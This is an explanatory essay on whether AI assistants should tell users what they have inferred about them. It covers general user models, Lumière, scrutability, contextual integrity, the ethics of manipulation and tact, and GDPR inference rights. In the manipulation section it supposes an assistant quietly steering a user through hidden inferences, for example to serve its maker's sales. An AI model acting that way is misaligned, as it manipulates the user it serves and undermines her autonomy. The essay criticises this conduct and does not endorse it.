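# Should AI assistants tell users what they have inferred about them?

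## What an assistant infers about its user and what it could reveal

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. To be useful, an assistant needs some idea of who the person is and what they want. People leave most of that unsaid, so the assistant guesses. For example, someone who asks for a gentler version of a message to a colleague has probably fallen out with that colleague, and an assistant that takes this into account will write a better message. Assistants now also act proactively on such guesses, doing or suggesting things nobody asked for.

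Suppose an assistant has access to a woman's calendar, messages and phone settings. One morning it mutes her notifications and proposes moving her three o'clock meeting to Thursday because it has inferred that she is exhausted, though she never said so. Should the assistant tell her what it concluded, and if so, how much and when? An inference disclosure shows a user something the assistant has inferred about them. It can improve legibility, which is how well the user can tell what the assistant believes about them and why it acts.

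### Observations and inferences

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a language model to help her write a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She tells the model nothing about her job, her relationship with the manager, or her medical history, but a model that has learned a lot about workplaces can still plausibly guess all three.

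The system gets from the email to the guess in two steps. It first extracts facts that the user stated: she woke up with a fever again, and she can send a client some work tonight. These are observations, meaning recorded facts about a user, such as a message sent or a calendar entry. Commercial assistants store many of them as "memories". The system then draws conclusions that she did not state. In an example from Monteiro and colleagues, it concludes with 78% confidence that the user may feel pressure to work while sick. It also concludes, based largely on the word "again", that she may have an ongoing health problem.

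An inference is a conclusion about a user that the user did not state, drawn from what they said or did. Some inferences are about outward facts, such as a job title, which could be checked against a payslip. Others are mental-state inferences, about what a user feels, believes, wants or intends. No document can settle whether Alice feels pressure to work. She is in the best position to know, which is one reason to show her the inference, though she may also be mistaken.

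### How a general user model works

A system's user model is the set of beliefs it holds about one user. In some systems it exists only as patterns of activity inside a neural network, so the user has no text to read, while in others it is ordinary text. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a text-based one, the general user model or GUM, which learns about a person from whatever they do on their computer.

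Software takes screenshots when the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images describes in writing what was on the screen and what the user did. An audit step then tries to block material the user would not expect the system to keep, such as a bank password. From what remains, a language model writes propositions about the user. For each one, it writes its reasoning first ("the user appears distracted, switching focus" between a recipe video and a draft), then the proposition, then a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to a maximum of 1. Shaikh and colleagues ask the model to state this score because the probabilities that language models assign internally to their own words tend to be overconfident. Each proposition also gets a decay score, so that "is eating ice cream" loses its relevance sooner than "is a Ph.D. student".

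When the system infers a new proposition, it searches its store for related ones, sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated, and rewrites those that the new evidence supports or contradicts. In one example, the store holds "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", at confidence 6. The system then infers, also at confidence 6, that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It revises the stored proposition to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at confidence 10. The system has turned two statements about behaviour into a stronger claim about the user's concentration, and given that claim complete certainty.

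An assistant called Gumbo uses the propositions to decide what to offer. If the model holds that the user is going to a friend's wedding in Chicago, owns no formal clothes and is short of money, Gumbo may suggest a search for cheap suit rental. Whether it interrupts the user with the idea depends on a comparison of expected benefits. Let *p* be the probability that the user would find value in the suggestion, *B* the benefit if so, *F* the cost of bothering them with a useless suggestion, and *M* the cost of withholding a useful one. Gumbo interrupts when

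*pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* > −*pM*

which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*). With a benefit of 6, a false-alarm cost of 3 and a cost of silence of 1, any suggestion with more than a 30% chance of being welcome gets through. A separate limit holds suggestions to one a minute. If Gumbo can carry out a suggestion without irreversible side effects, it goes ahead and presents the result. The language model supplies *p*, *B*, *F* and *M* too, on the basis of what the GUM holds about the user. So a proactive suggestion rests on more guesses than the one a user would think to ask about.

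Shaikh and colleagues tested the accuracy of these guesses twice. In the first test, 18 people each gave a GUM their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its propositions. They rated 76% accurate, including every proposition with the maximum confidence score. In the second, five people let Gumbo watch their screens for five days and rated 79% of the sampled propositions accurate. The Brier score was 0.17 in the email test and 0.28 in the screen test. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better.

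They call both results well calibrated. That is fair for the email test but harder to defend for the screen test, where a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Most of the error came from giving true statements low confidence scores. That is the safer way to be wrong if the score decides whether to interrupt somebody. It is less obviously harmless if the user sees the score, because many true statements would then look uncertain. And five participants, all acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances, can't settle much.

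Participants marked several propositions about their states of mind as correct, including that one person might be under stress from unread emails and that another was unhappy at work. One participant felt validated by the proposition about stress, but another found such statements judgmental. A third wanted only the suggestions, and would have hidden statements about ability even if they were true. Shaikh and colleagues had not designed Gumbo as a way for users to see themselves, and they ask whether it should show users the raw model, a sanitised version or nothing.

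### Where the question came from

The question is older than language models. In 1993, Microsoft began work on Lumière, a system that tracked how people used the Excel spreadsheet program and estimated what help they needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes its core as a Bayesian network, a map of probabilistic links between causes and their visible signs. Someone who would welcome help is more likely to search through several menus, undo recent actions, or stop after a burst of activity. The network also allowed for other reasons to stop, such as a ringing phone. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, the system offered it in a small window. Users could adjust the threshold with a "volume control", and if they ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed.

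Before building the system, the team had human experts do its job. The experts sat in another room, watched users' screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts were often unsure what a user was trying to do, and their wrong guesses misled users, who read the advice carefully, took it seriously and began experimenting with whatever feature it described. The experts took this behaviour as confirmation that they had guessed right and sent more of the same advice. With practice, they turned to conditional wording ("if you are trying to do x, then..."), which shows users the guess and leaves them free to reject it.

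The Office Assistant, the cartoon helper that many people remember as a paperclip, came out of this research in 1997 but was more limited. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no lasting profile of the user, made no unprompted offers based on the estimated probability, and showed what it had inferred only when the user asked for help.

Lumière's designers mainly wanted to get the guess right. Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, doubted that designers could do so for context-aware systems, which sense a person's surroundings and adjust to them, for instance by redirecting phone calls to whichever office someone has walked into. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), they argued that moods, intentions and relationships shape what people want in ways no sensor will capture, so users must be able to judge for themselves. That requires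 showing users what the systems "know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it".

One of their examples is a thermostat. It displays the temperature it is trying to reach, so a person in a hot room can tell whether the setting is wrong or the air conditioner has broken. If the display were hidden, the machine might still work just as well, but its owner couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Another example is PEPYS, a research system that recorded people's movements around a laboratory and inferred, often incorrectly, what they were doing, without giving them any sign of this. One of the two authors discovered that it had been tracking her before she volunteered to use it.

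Bellotti and Edwards went further and predicted that systems relying on clever machine interpretation of human situations were "destined to fail". GUM's accuracy suggests this prediction was too strong. Their case for disclosure still holds, because a model that is right four times in five acts on a mistake one time in five, and only the user is well placed to notice.

In *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (1994), Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, went further and described software that let people view the model a system held of them and help keep it correct. She tried it in a coach for users of a text editor and in a film adviser. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001) gives the example of Jane, whose personalised newspaper shows her a story about a Flipper film. Kay thought Jane should be able to find out that the system had inferred she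 liked such films, and that it had done so because she rated several of them highly and ordered others online. A user model is scrutable if its subject can inspect and correct it in this way. Kay's strongest reason for wanting scrutable models was that users should feel in control, since people who know that a screen has been adapted to them naturally wonder what they are missing.

Making a model open to inspection does not ensure that people understand it. *How to give the user a sense of control* reports on a tutoring system built specifically to let students scrutinise how it adapted to them. Evaluators found that the students could not do this, and the developers had to redesign the explanations completely.

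### Five things to disclose

The woman with the muted phone could learn any of five things, and an assistant can reveal each of them without the others.

| What the assistant discloses | What she might read |
|---|---|
| That inferring takes place | "This assistant estimates how you are doing from your calendar and messages." |
| The evidence | "You sent messages after 1 a.m. on three nights this week." |
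| The inferred state and its confidence | "You are probably exhausted (70%)." |
| Why the evidence pointed to that state | "You rarely write after 11 p.m., so these nights suggest lost sleep." |
| The action that followed | "Notifications are off until noon. Move the 3 p.m. meeting to Thursday?" |

A GUM already stores most of this as text: the observations, the proposition with its score, the reasoning, and the suggestion. Designers have to decide which of these to show the user.

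How well she can correct a mistake depends on what the assistant reveals. Suppose she spent the week in Tokyo and sent those messages in the middle of the local afternoon. If she sees only the action, she can switch notifications back on, but the same thing will happen tomorrow. If she sees only the state, she can reply that she feels fine, but she won't know what misled the assistant. The evidence would show her that at once, and the reasoning would show her which rule to fix.

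Showing only the evidence lets the user draw the conclusion herself and spares her being told by a machine that she is exhausted. But it leaves out the conclusion the assistant acted on, so she may mistake a judgement about her for a neutral list of facts.

This assumes the disclosure is faithful, meaning it names the inference that caused the action. If the assistant moved the meeting because two calendar entries clashed, and a language model wrote the line about exhaustion afterwards because it sounded plausible, then she is correcting a belief that had no effect on the decision.

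### When to disclose

An assistant could provide a profile that the user can open at any time. Gumbo has a page that lists its propositions, which the user can edit, delete or add to. A profile interrupts nobody and shows the whole model of the user at once, but it works only if people look at it. During the five-day trial, two participants grew used to Gumbo and at times forgot that it was processing what they did. People remembered that it was still running only when they returned to the list of propositions.

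Disclosing an inference before acting on it lets the user veto the action, but it also interrupts her, and in this case, if the assistant is right, she needs fewer interruptions. Bellotti and Edwards proposed that what the system does should depend on how much doubt there is about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, the system can act, provided that correcting it is easy. If the doubt is significant, the user should confirm first, and if the system has no real basis for a guess, it should just offer the choices. By that standard, the assistant in the example behaves sensibly. It mutes notifications without asking first because they are easy to restore. It asks before moving the meeting because it is much less certain that she wants this, and other people have planned around the meeting.

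An assistant can also disclose an inference while acting on it, for example with a line on the lock screen explaining why the phone is silent, or it can wait until afterwards. Lumière did something similar when it listed, at the end of a session, topics that the user seemed to have struggled with. The user may have more attention to spare for a summary in the evening, but by then she has already missed the call. Disclosure on request takes the least attention, but users won't ask why an assistant did something they haven't noticed, or about inferences they don't know it makes.

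There is some older evidence on when a system should interrupt its user. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour* (Cheverst, Byun and colleagues, 2005) describes an office system that learned when its user liked the fan on. The user could inspect and overrule the "if-then" rules it had learned, each of which had a confidence level. To plan when the system should interrupt, the paper draws on a review by McFarlane and Latorella, who distinguish interruptions that come immediately, at a moment the user has agreed to, at a moment the system picks, or in a batch at a fixed time. For work at a desktop computer, agreeing on the moment gave the best task performance in almost every situation, and only urgent matters did better with an immediate interruption. Task performance is a narrow measure, though, and telling a user "you are exhausted" may have effects it doesn't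 capture.

### Contextual integrity

Whether an assistant should infer something about its user at all is a question about privacy, and much of the research on it uses a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Even a critique, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, acknowledges that it has become a dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

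The theory holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from, so it does not equate privacy with secrecy. According to *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a full description of such a norm has five parts: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a person who tells a good friend about their troubled marriage has every reason to be angry if the friend passes it on.

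Inference is hard to fit into this scheme because it changes the type of information without anyone sending anything new. Nissenbaum describes a food chain in which higher-order data is derived from lower-order data, and asks whether the norms that govern the lower-order data are enough for what is inferred from it. In the example of Alice's email, an employee may properly tell a manager that she has a fever today and ask a program to help with the wording, but it doesn't follow that the program may keep a note of a possible chronic illness. An inference can also reach other people. If the assistant asks the exhausted user's colleagues to move the meeting and gives her exhaustion as the reason, it tells them a conclusion she never stated.

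GUM's audit step is an attempt to implement the theory in software. For each observation, a language model answers questions about its data type, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then determines whether it should enter the user model. In the email test, participants flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violations of their privacy. One person, who was surprised to see friends named, flagged two. Another, whose GUM had wrongly inferred their interests from a phishing email, flagged three.

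In the screen test, the audit step made a subtler error. One participant had viewed and discussed some sensitive topics with other people, and the audit step treated this as permission for the GUM to save them too. Under the theory, this was a mistake because the recipient had changed. The participant wanted the GUM held to a stricter standard than the context implied, and wanted users to be able to audit the audit step.

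## Ethical arguments for and against telling people what has been inferred about them

Contextual integrity helps to decide whether an assistant may infer that a woman is exhausted, but not whether it is then obliged to tell her. Most of the relevant philosophy is about people, such as friends who scheme for someone's benefit or families that never mention a father's drinking. Part of the dispute is how far it applies to a program.

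### Manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion openly offers someone reasons or incentives. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, but she still understands why she takes it. Someone who has been manipulated does not fully understand why she acted as she did.

Susser and colleagues give the example of a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, his friends tempt him by putting fine martinis in front of him, and he gives in, knowing what they are doing. In the other, he plans an evening of drinking, though he agrees it is a bad idea. His friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues think that only the friends who posted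 the articles manipulated him, although they steered him towards the choice he thought better. So well-meant influence can still be manipulation, which matters for assistants because their makers usually claim to be helping.

The argument for disclosure runs as follows:

1. Deliberately hidden influence on a person's decisions undermines her autonomy, because she acts on someone else's reasons while taking them for her own.
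2. An assistant that uses an inference to steer her, and keeps the inference from her, influences her in this way.
3. So it should tell her about the inference or stop steering her with it.

Suppose the assistant writes only "Thursday is quieter. Move the 3 p.m. meeting?" The statement is true, and the woman agrees to the move. She thinks she has made a decision about her calendar, but the assistant was managing her tiredness. This is uncomfortably close to the case of the articles about calories.

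The second premise is weaker than it looks. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone means it to be hidden, and a designer who left out the reason to save space on a lock screen didn't mean to hide anything. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* adopts a broader view from the philosopher Michael Klenk, on which carelessness is enough to make an influence manipulative. This view fits assistants better, since nobody at the company decides what to hide from this woman.

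Another question is how much someone who influences others must reveal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. By the same standard, a woman who knows that her assistant adjusts her phone to how she seems to be doing can guess why it is silent. She could not guess that the assistant had cleared her afternoon because its maker had found that rested users buy more. "You are probably exhausted" would be true in both cases, so she may need to know whose purpose the action serves as well as what the assistant has inferred.

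Openness also does not make every influence acceptable. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to make a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because she can see what he is doing. They may be right that it isn't manipulation, but he is still wronging her. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied that it offered this as a way to target advertisements. Opening an advertisement with "You seem to feel useless today" would disclose the inference without making the advertisement any more acceptable.

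### Publicity

Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the person acting could not publicly admit the principle behind it. By the same reasoning, an assistant's legitimate influence on a user would survive its designers admitting it to that user, but some uses of inferences would not. Designers should therefore use an inference only in ways they would be willing to reveal. The muted phone easily meets this standard, while advertising to teenagers at their lowest moments does not.

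Some harmless influences also fail this test because they stop working once they are mentioned. An assistant might infer that a user is nervous before a talk and keep its answers short and calm. Explaining this would probably make her more nervous, yet she has no reason to object to the practice. A fairer test is whether she would accept the practice if the designers described it to her beforehand in general terms. However, an assistant could pass that test without ever telling users what it had inferred about them.

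One could instead require companies to display every inference their assistants make. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". Employers, for instance, write bland references. A company under this rule might have its assistant write "Busy week" while still acting on an estimate that the user is exhausted. The user would then understand less despite being shown more. Storing the user model as text offers some protection, because an auditor can compare what the system stores with what it displays.

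### Correction

An assistant that misjudges a user's state of mind will keep acting on the mistake until someone corrects it. Often only the user can notice the mistake, and she cannot correct an inference she cannot see, so the assistant should show it to her. The argument is strongest in cases like that of the woman whose messages seemed late because she was in Tokyo.

A user may not be the final authority on what goes on in her own mind. *Communication and deniability*, a study of how people react when speakers deny what they meant, observes that speakers can always claim privileged access to their past intentions. Listeners may therefore avoid arguing. But liars can make the same claim, and honest people make mistakes. Tired people, for example, tend to insist that they are fine. Farina cites experiments by Wegner and Wheatley (1999) in which participants reported consciously willing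 actions that they had not willed.

The argument can still hold if it treats her objection as evidence the assistant lacked, rather than as a final verdict. Whether she is exhausted is also a separate question from whether she wants a quieter morning. She can be wrong about being exhausted, but she knows what kind of morning she wants and has the authority to decide it, because it is her phone and her meeting. An assistant might reasonably turn her notifications back on while still thinking that she is tired.

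### Tact

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended leaving things unsaid in his 1998 essay "Concealment and Exposure". According to D'Arcy's review of *Concealment And Exposure*, the book built around it, Nagel starts from the "chaotic, tropical luxuriance" of people's inner lives. Colleagues could not deal with each other if they had to respond to every passing thought and mood, so people hold a great deal back and tactfully ignore much of what others let slip. Nagel does not think this is dishonest, because everyone understands the convention.

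The sociologist Erving Goffman described a related habit, civil inattention. *The ethics of inattention* (2021) defines it as "the social norm of showing a proper amount of indifference to others". Together these ideas give an argument against disclosure:

1. People can live and work together only if they leave unsaid much of what they notice about one another.
2. A person's exhaustion, sadness or fear is often among the things best left unsaid.
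3. An assistant that takes part in someone's daily life should follow the same convention.
4. So it should often keep such inferences to itself.

An assistant's silence about a particular inference counts as tact only if its user already knows that it makes inferences of that kind. A considerate colleague who saw the woman yawning might mention that Thursday was quieter and offer to move the meeting, without telling her that she looked dreadful. His offer could match, word for word, the message that looked like manipulation when the assistant sent it. But she knows that colleagues notice yawns, so she can work out why he is being kind. If she has no idea that her phone estimates exhaustion, she can't work out the reason for the assistant's offer.

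The third premise has a deeper problem. Strangers who practise civil inattention also avoid looking too closely, whereas the assistant has been reading her messages all week. If it then says nothing, it hides its attention. *The ethics of inattention* treats facial recognition as a technology that can disrupt civil inattention in public places, and software that infers moods from private messages goes further. Someone who takes tact seriously should therefore want assistants to infer less.

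Silence has also protected people who did not deserve it. *Transparency, Privacy and Civil Inattention* notes that many political struggles involved publicising matters that others wanted to keep private, such as domestic violence and child abuse. Berstler's *The Structure of Open Secrets* analyses groups in which nearly everyone knows something, a norm forbids them to acknowledge it, and the norm is itself an open secret. For example, a mother and son clear away bottles around a father who has passed out on the couch, and neither ever mentions it. Such a norm is hard to change because nobody can discuss it. MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem* quotes Berstler as saying that these norms are "often moral disasters".

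Berstler allows exceptions. In one of her examples, a family pretends that a grandmother's unfair will was fair, because the son who gained from it would only make a scene and cut off his relatives if challenged. An assistant must not stay silent about what it has inferred when the user asks.

### Common knowledge

The psychologist Steven Pinker's work suggests that telling a user she is tired would change something even if she already knows it and has guessed why her phone is quiet, so tact may still matter. Rothman (2025), in *Do You Know What I Know?*, explains Pinker's distinction between mutual knowledge, which several people hold without being sure that the others do, and common knowledge, which everyone holds, everyone knows that everyone holds, and so on without end. When the boy says the emperor is naked, he tells the crowd nothing new, but he makes the emperor's nakedness common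 knowledge, and the crowd's deference turns to ridicule.

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, argue that people treat language as a digital medium, in which a plain sentence creates common knowledge and a hint does not. A direct request therefore differs in kind from an indirect one, even if both people are confident of what the hint meant. The paper adds that hints protect people from the distress of discovering that they had different kinds of relationship in mind.

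The argument against disclosure is that relationships depend partly on what both parties openly acknowledge, and that stating a shared suspicion makes it openly acknowledged. Disclosing an inference can therefore change the relationship even when it tells the user nothing new, and deleting the message doesn't undo the change. For example, a woman might think of her assistant as a secretary until it tells her, "You are probably exhausted (70%)." It now sounds more like a nurse, and she has to accept the description, dispute it or pointedly ignore it.

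However, a user may have no relationship with an assistant for the disclosure to alter, just as nobody has one with a thermostat that displays the temperature. The worry is strongest for users who treat an assistant as a companion, and wherever other people can read the exchange. If the woman's employer runs the assistant and keeps its messages, a written statement that she was too tired to work leaves her unable to plausibly deny it, which she may need to do.

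Common knowledge is useful as well as dangerous. Rothman gives the example of the psychoanalyst Orna Guralnik, who encourages couples to explain their shared problem to each other until each is sure that they both understand it. Only then can they decide whether to act. The woman and her assistant also need to coordinate her day. To do that, they need to agree on a plan and perhaps on the reason for it, but they hardly need to agree on a percentage. If the assistant asks whether a quieter morning would help, she can say yes without accepting a description of herself.

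### An interest in not knowing

People may have good reason to choose not to know something relevant to their interests, which Pinker calls the paradox of rational ignorance. Someone whose parent died of an incurable inherited disease may sensibly refuse the genetic test, because the result would do little for her health and might make her unhappy for years, and she could not unlearn it. An assistant that can infer such things should not force them on her.

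Exhaustion hardly qualifies, since she can do something about it. But late nights combined with slower typing might also suggest depression, or the early stages of a neurological disease. Mooradian (2024), in *Conversational Agents and Personal Privacy Harms Case Study*, imagines an agent called iSoph that infers highly sensitive facts that may surprise its users and might even lead them to self-discovery. Farina's account of autonomy suggests that users would sometimes be grateful for this, because people need to know their own emotions, and what those emotions tend to make them do, in order to judge whether an action fits their values. For example, a woman about to resign in anger might be glad to hear how little she had slept.

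The user should decide whether to remain ignorant, though, and a designer who quietly withholds an inference decides for her. The assistant can't wait until it has found something before asking, because the question "Would you like to know what your typing suggests about your health?" already suggests that it has. It would have to ask every user in advance which kinds of inference she wants to hear about. If she declines to hear about her health, the assistant should not secretly act on health inferences either, or the objection from manipulation applies again. An emergency might justify an exception.

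### Inferences that are wrong to draw

All these arguments assume that the assistant may draw the inference, and they concern only what it should do next. Some philosophers think that forming a belief about someone can itself wrong that person, which they call doxastic wronging. According to *How can beliefs wrong* (2020), a man who thinks others inferior because of their race or sex insults them even if he respects all their rights and they never find out. A friend who rushes to judgement about someone's character also seems open to moral criticism.

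*A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu, 2020) distinguishes doxastic wronging from moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. On that view, a damaging conclusion about someone might need stronger evidence than a harmless one. Doxastic wronging concerns what people owe one another, given that their beliefs about each other are part of their relationships.

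If forming a belief about someone can wrong them, and an inference is enough like a belief, then disclosing the inference afterward cannot prevent the wrong. Inferring from a woman's late messages that she is exhausted seems innocent. But if the assistant reached the same conclusion because she has small children and it rates mothers as less able to cope, she might well object, even if she was exhausted. Showing her the evidence would let her complain but might also add to the insult.

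The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considers a more serious case, the COMPAS system, whose predictions about defendants can lead to unjustly biased sentences. Those sentences are clearly wrong, but the institute raises the possibility that the predictions are also morally wrong, regardless of what a court does with them.

It is hard to see how a confidence score could express contempt, and *How can beliefs wrong* concedes that the idea that a belief can wrong someone is puzzling even when the believer is human. The complaint seems stronger against the system's designers. A neighbour who sees a light on at 2 a.m. can hardly help concluding that someone is awake, but designers choose which inferences a system will draw and store, and they can block a whole category of them. So they can be at fault for an inference whether or not a computer has beliefs in the full sense.

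The same complaint can also be made on privacy grounds. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) argues that inference creates information that the person never shared, while privacy law mostly deals with information that someone collected or revealed. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposing Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anybody's right to privacy.

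Mainz's principle permits less than it seems to. It covers only the drawing of inferences, so it does not permit the assistant to tell colleagues that the woman is exhausted. It also allows that an inference can wrong her without breaching her privacy, for example by insulting her. And its application depends on what "legitimately" means. She gave the assistant her calendar so that it could arrange meetings, and contextual integrity was meant to settle whether this also entitles it to study her sleep. If it does not, the remedy is to stop drawing the inference and delete what the system has stored, and telling her about the inference can at most help her demand that.

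### Volunteering and answering

Keeping quiet is morally very different from giving a false answer. In his commentary on "Confidentiality Concerns", P. Aarne Vesilind discusses Bernhard, whose adviser has told him something about another student's exam. Vesilind thinks Bernhard does not deceive the other student by saying nothing, but would be lying if she asked and he denied having heard anything. Anderson-Gold (2011), in *Privacy, Respect and the Virtues of Reticence in Kant*, notes that many readers take Kant's strict ban on lying to imply an equally strict duty to tell the truth. Vesilind's example shows why the ban does not imply that duty.

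Of the arguments for disclosure, only the one about manipulation clearly supports a duty to tell users about inferences without being asked. A user who doesn't know she is being influenced has no reason to ask, so a promise to answer questions does not protect her. The assistant must tell her while she is making the decision, because a later explanation would only reveal that it had steered her. The need to correct mistakes supports volunteering an inference when an error would do serious harm or keep recurring. For inferences that the system has stored but not used, a profile the user can open is enough. The hypothetical version of the publicity test supports only a duty to answer when asked, since designers who would be ashamed to answer have already failed it.

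Tact and common knowledge are reasons to volunteer less, but neither excuses a false answer. Nagel's defence of reticence depends on conventions that everyone understands, and no such convention covers lying to someone who sincerely wants to know. A user who asks has also chosen to bring the matter into the open and given up her interest in not knowing, at least on the point she raised. If she asks why her phone is silent, the assistant must mention her exhaustion but need not add what it suspects about her marriage.

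A duty to answer also depends on a standing notice that the assistant infers users' states of mind, since otherwise they would not know to ask. Vesilind adds that silence deceives people only when they expect to be told. If a company advertises that its assistant always explains itself, users will expect this, and the assistant's silence will mislead them.

Careful wording can resolve much of the conflict between candour and tact. The experts who stood in for Lumière learned to phrase their guesses conditionally, and the same approach works here. "Notifications are off until noon, in case you need rest after three late nights" includes the inference, the evidence and the action. The woman can correct it by replying that she was in Tokyo, or turn the notifications back on without discussing how she feels.

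## The proposed right to reasonable inferences and what the law now requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that these rights are weakest for inferences, which they call "economy class" personal data. They propose a new right covering the riskiest inferences. A company would have to show that such inferences were reasonable before drawing them on a large scale, and the people concerned could challenge them afterwards.

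The proposed right goes well beyond disclosure. If an assistant displays "You are probably exhausted (70%)" based on the hours at which a user sends messages, the company would also have to explain why those hours are acceptable evidence about her health and how often conclusions of this kind turn out to be true.

### Why the GDPR protects inferences poorly

The regulation has two articles on what companies must tell people without being asked. Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from someone, and it requires a notice at that moment, before any inference exists. Article 14 applies when the company gets the data from someone else, such as by buying a credit score. Wachter and Mittelstadt read neither article as covering inferences that the company draws itself. The assistant's maker must tell the woman that the assistant reads her calendar and messages, and why, but need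 not tell her that it has inferred she is exhausted.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a user request a copy of her personal data at any time. But she has to know which company to ask, and the company may withhold information if disclosing it would harm the rights of others or reveal its own trade secrets.

Her other rights also have gaps. She can have inaccurate data corrected, which is simple for a date of birth but much harder for a judgement such as "high-risk borrower", because no record could prove it wrong. She can object to the processing of her data, but only an objection to direct marketing is certain to succeed. In other cases the company may reply that it has "compelling legitimate grounds" to continue, which the regulation does not define. She can take her data to a competitor, but only the data she provided and the data the company observed, so she could move her old messages to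 another assistant but not the profile that the first assistant built from them.

All of this assumes that an inference is personal data, which lawyers disputed. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities that issued guidance until 2018, thought that it was. It considered information personal if its content, purpose or likely result relates to an identifiable person, even if the information is untrue or unproven. One of its examples is a child's drawing of her family, which may reveal how her parents behave and is therefore their personal data as well as hers. By this test, a guess that a user is exhausted is personal data. The Working Party's guidance was not binding, unlike rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

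### YS and Nowak

In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the document in which an official had analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about an applicant in the document, such as name, religion and language, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that data protection law exists to protect privacy, whereas giving applicants the analysis would serve a right to see administrative documents. It also held that a full and intelligible summary of the facts was enough to meet an applicant's request for them.

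The court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had illustrated the distinction with a person's weight. Giving the weight in kilograms and describing the person as "obese" may both express a fact. The reasoning that leads from the kilograms to "obese" is not a fact about the person, so in her view it is not personal data.

*Nowak* (2017) seemed to go the other way. Peter Nowak had taken a professional exam in Ireland and wanted access to his marked script. The court decided that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It said that opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person, but that the rights attached to such data depend on why somebody collected it. Because an exam is meant to find out what a candidate knows, he cannot use the right to correction to improve his answers afterwards, but he can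 use it if someone mixed up the scripts or if the written comments do not accurately record what the examiner thought.

Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that the court in *Nowak* counted inferences as personal data but gave people little power over them. They argue that the court has consistently treated data protection law as a way to check the information that goes into a decision. Anyone who thinks the conclusion itself is wrong must look to other laws. That may be acceptable in immigration cases, where applicants can appeal to a higher court, but private companies often have no appeal procedure.

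Wachter and Mittelstadt's reading of *Nowak* is probably right, but others are possible. The court said that an examiner's comments may be subject to correction and erasure, and they have to rely on the court's examples to argue that it did not mean the substance of the comments. They also accept that the result could differ where the two sides are not adversaries. A bank assessing a borrower has its own interests to protect, but an assistant that guesses whether its user is tired is supposed to be working for her. Her claim to correct the guess is therefore much stronger than Nowak's claim to correct his mark.

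For now, *Nowak* allows an exam candidate to check whether the record matches the examiner's opinion, but not whether the opinion is right. If the same rule applied to AI assistants, a user would be entitled to a faithful account of what the assistant inferred about her, but not to challenge whether the inference was correct.

### What a company would have to justify

The proposed right covers only "high-risk inferences". An inference can qualify in either of two ways:

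1. It invades privacy or damages reputation, or is very likely to do so in future.
2. It is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it for an important decision.

An important decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. In a short summary for an Oxford law blog, Wachter and Mittelstadt join the two conditions with "and", so an inference would have to meet both. In the full article they prefer "or" because they think requiring both would set the threshold too high, but they leave the choice open to debate.

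This choice matters a great deal for assistants. Exhaustion is hard to verify, but muting a phone for a morning is hardly an important decision, so the second condition fails. The inference's high-risk status then depends on whether it invades her privacy. If the assistant keeps the inference on her phone and uses it only to silence notifications, a company could argue that her privacy is intact. If the assistant belongs to her employer, the inference could damage her reputation and even her career. Under the version with "and", most of what a personal assistant infers would not count as high-risk.

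For inferences that do qualify, the company would have to justify three things before deploying the system at scale:

1. **The data.** Why is it acceptable to draw this inference from this source?
2. **The inference.** Why is it relevant to the purpose, and acceptable for that purpose?
3. **The method.** Are the data and the technique accurate and statistically reliable?

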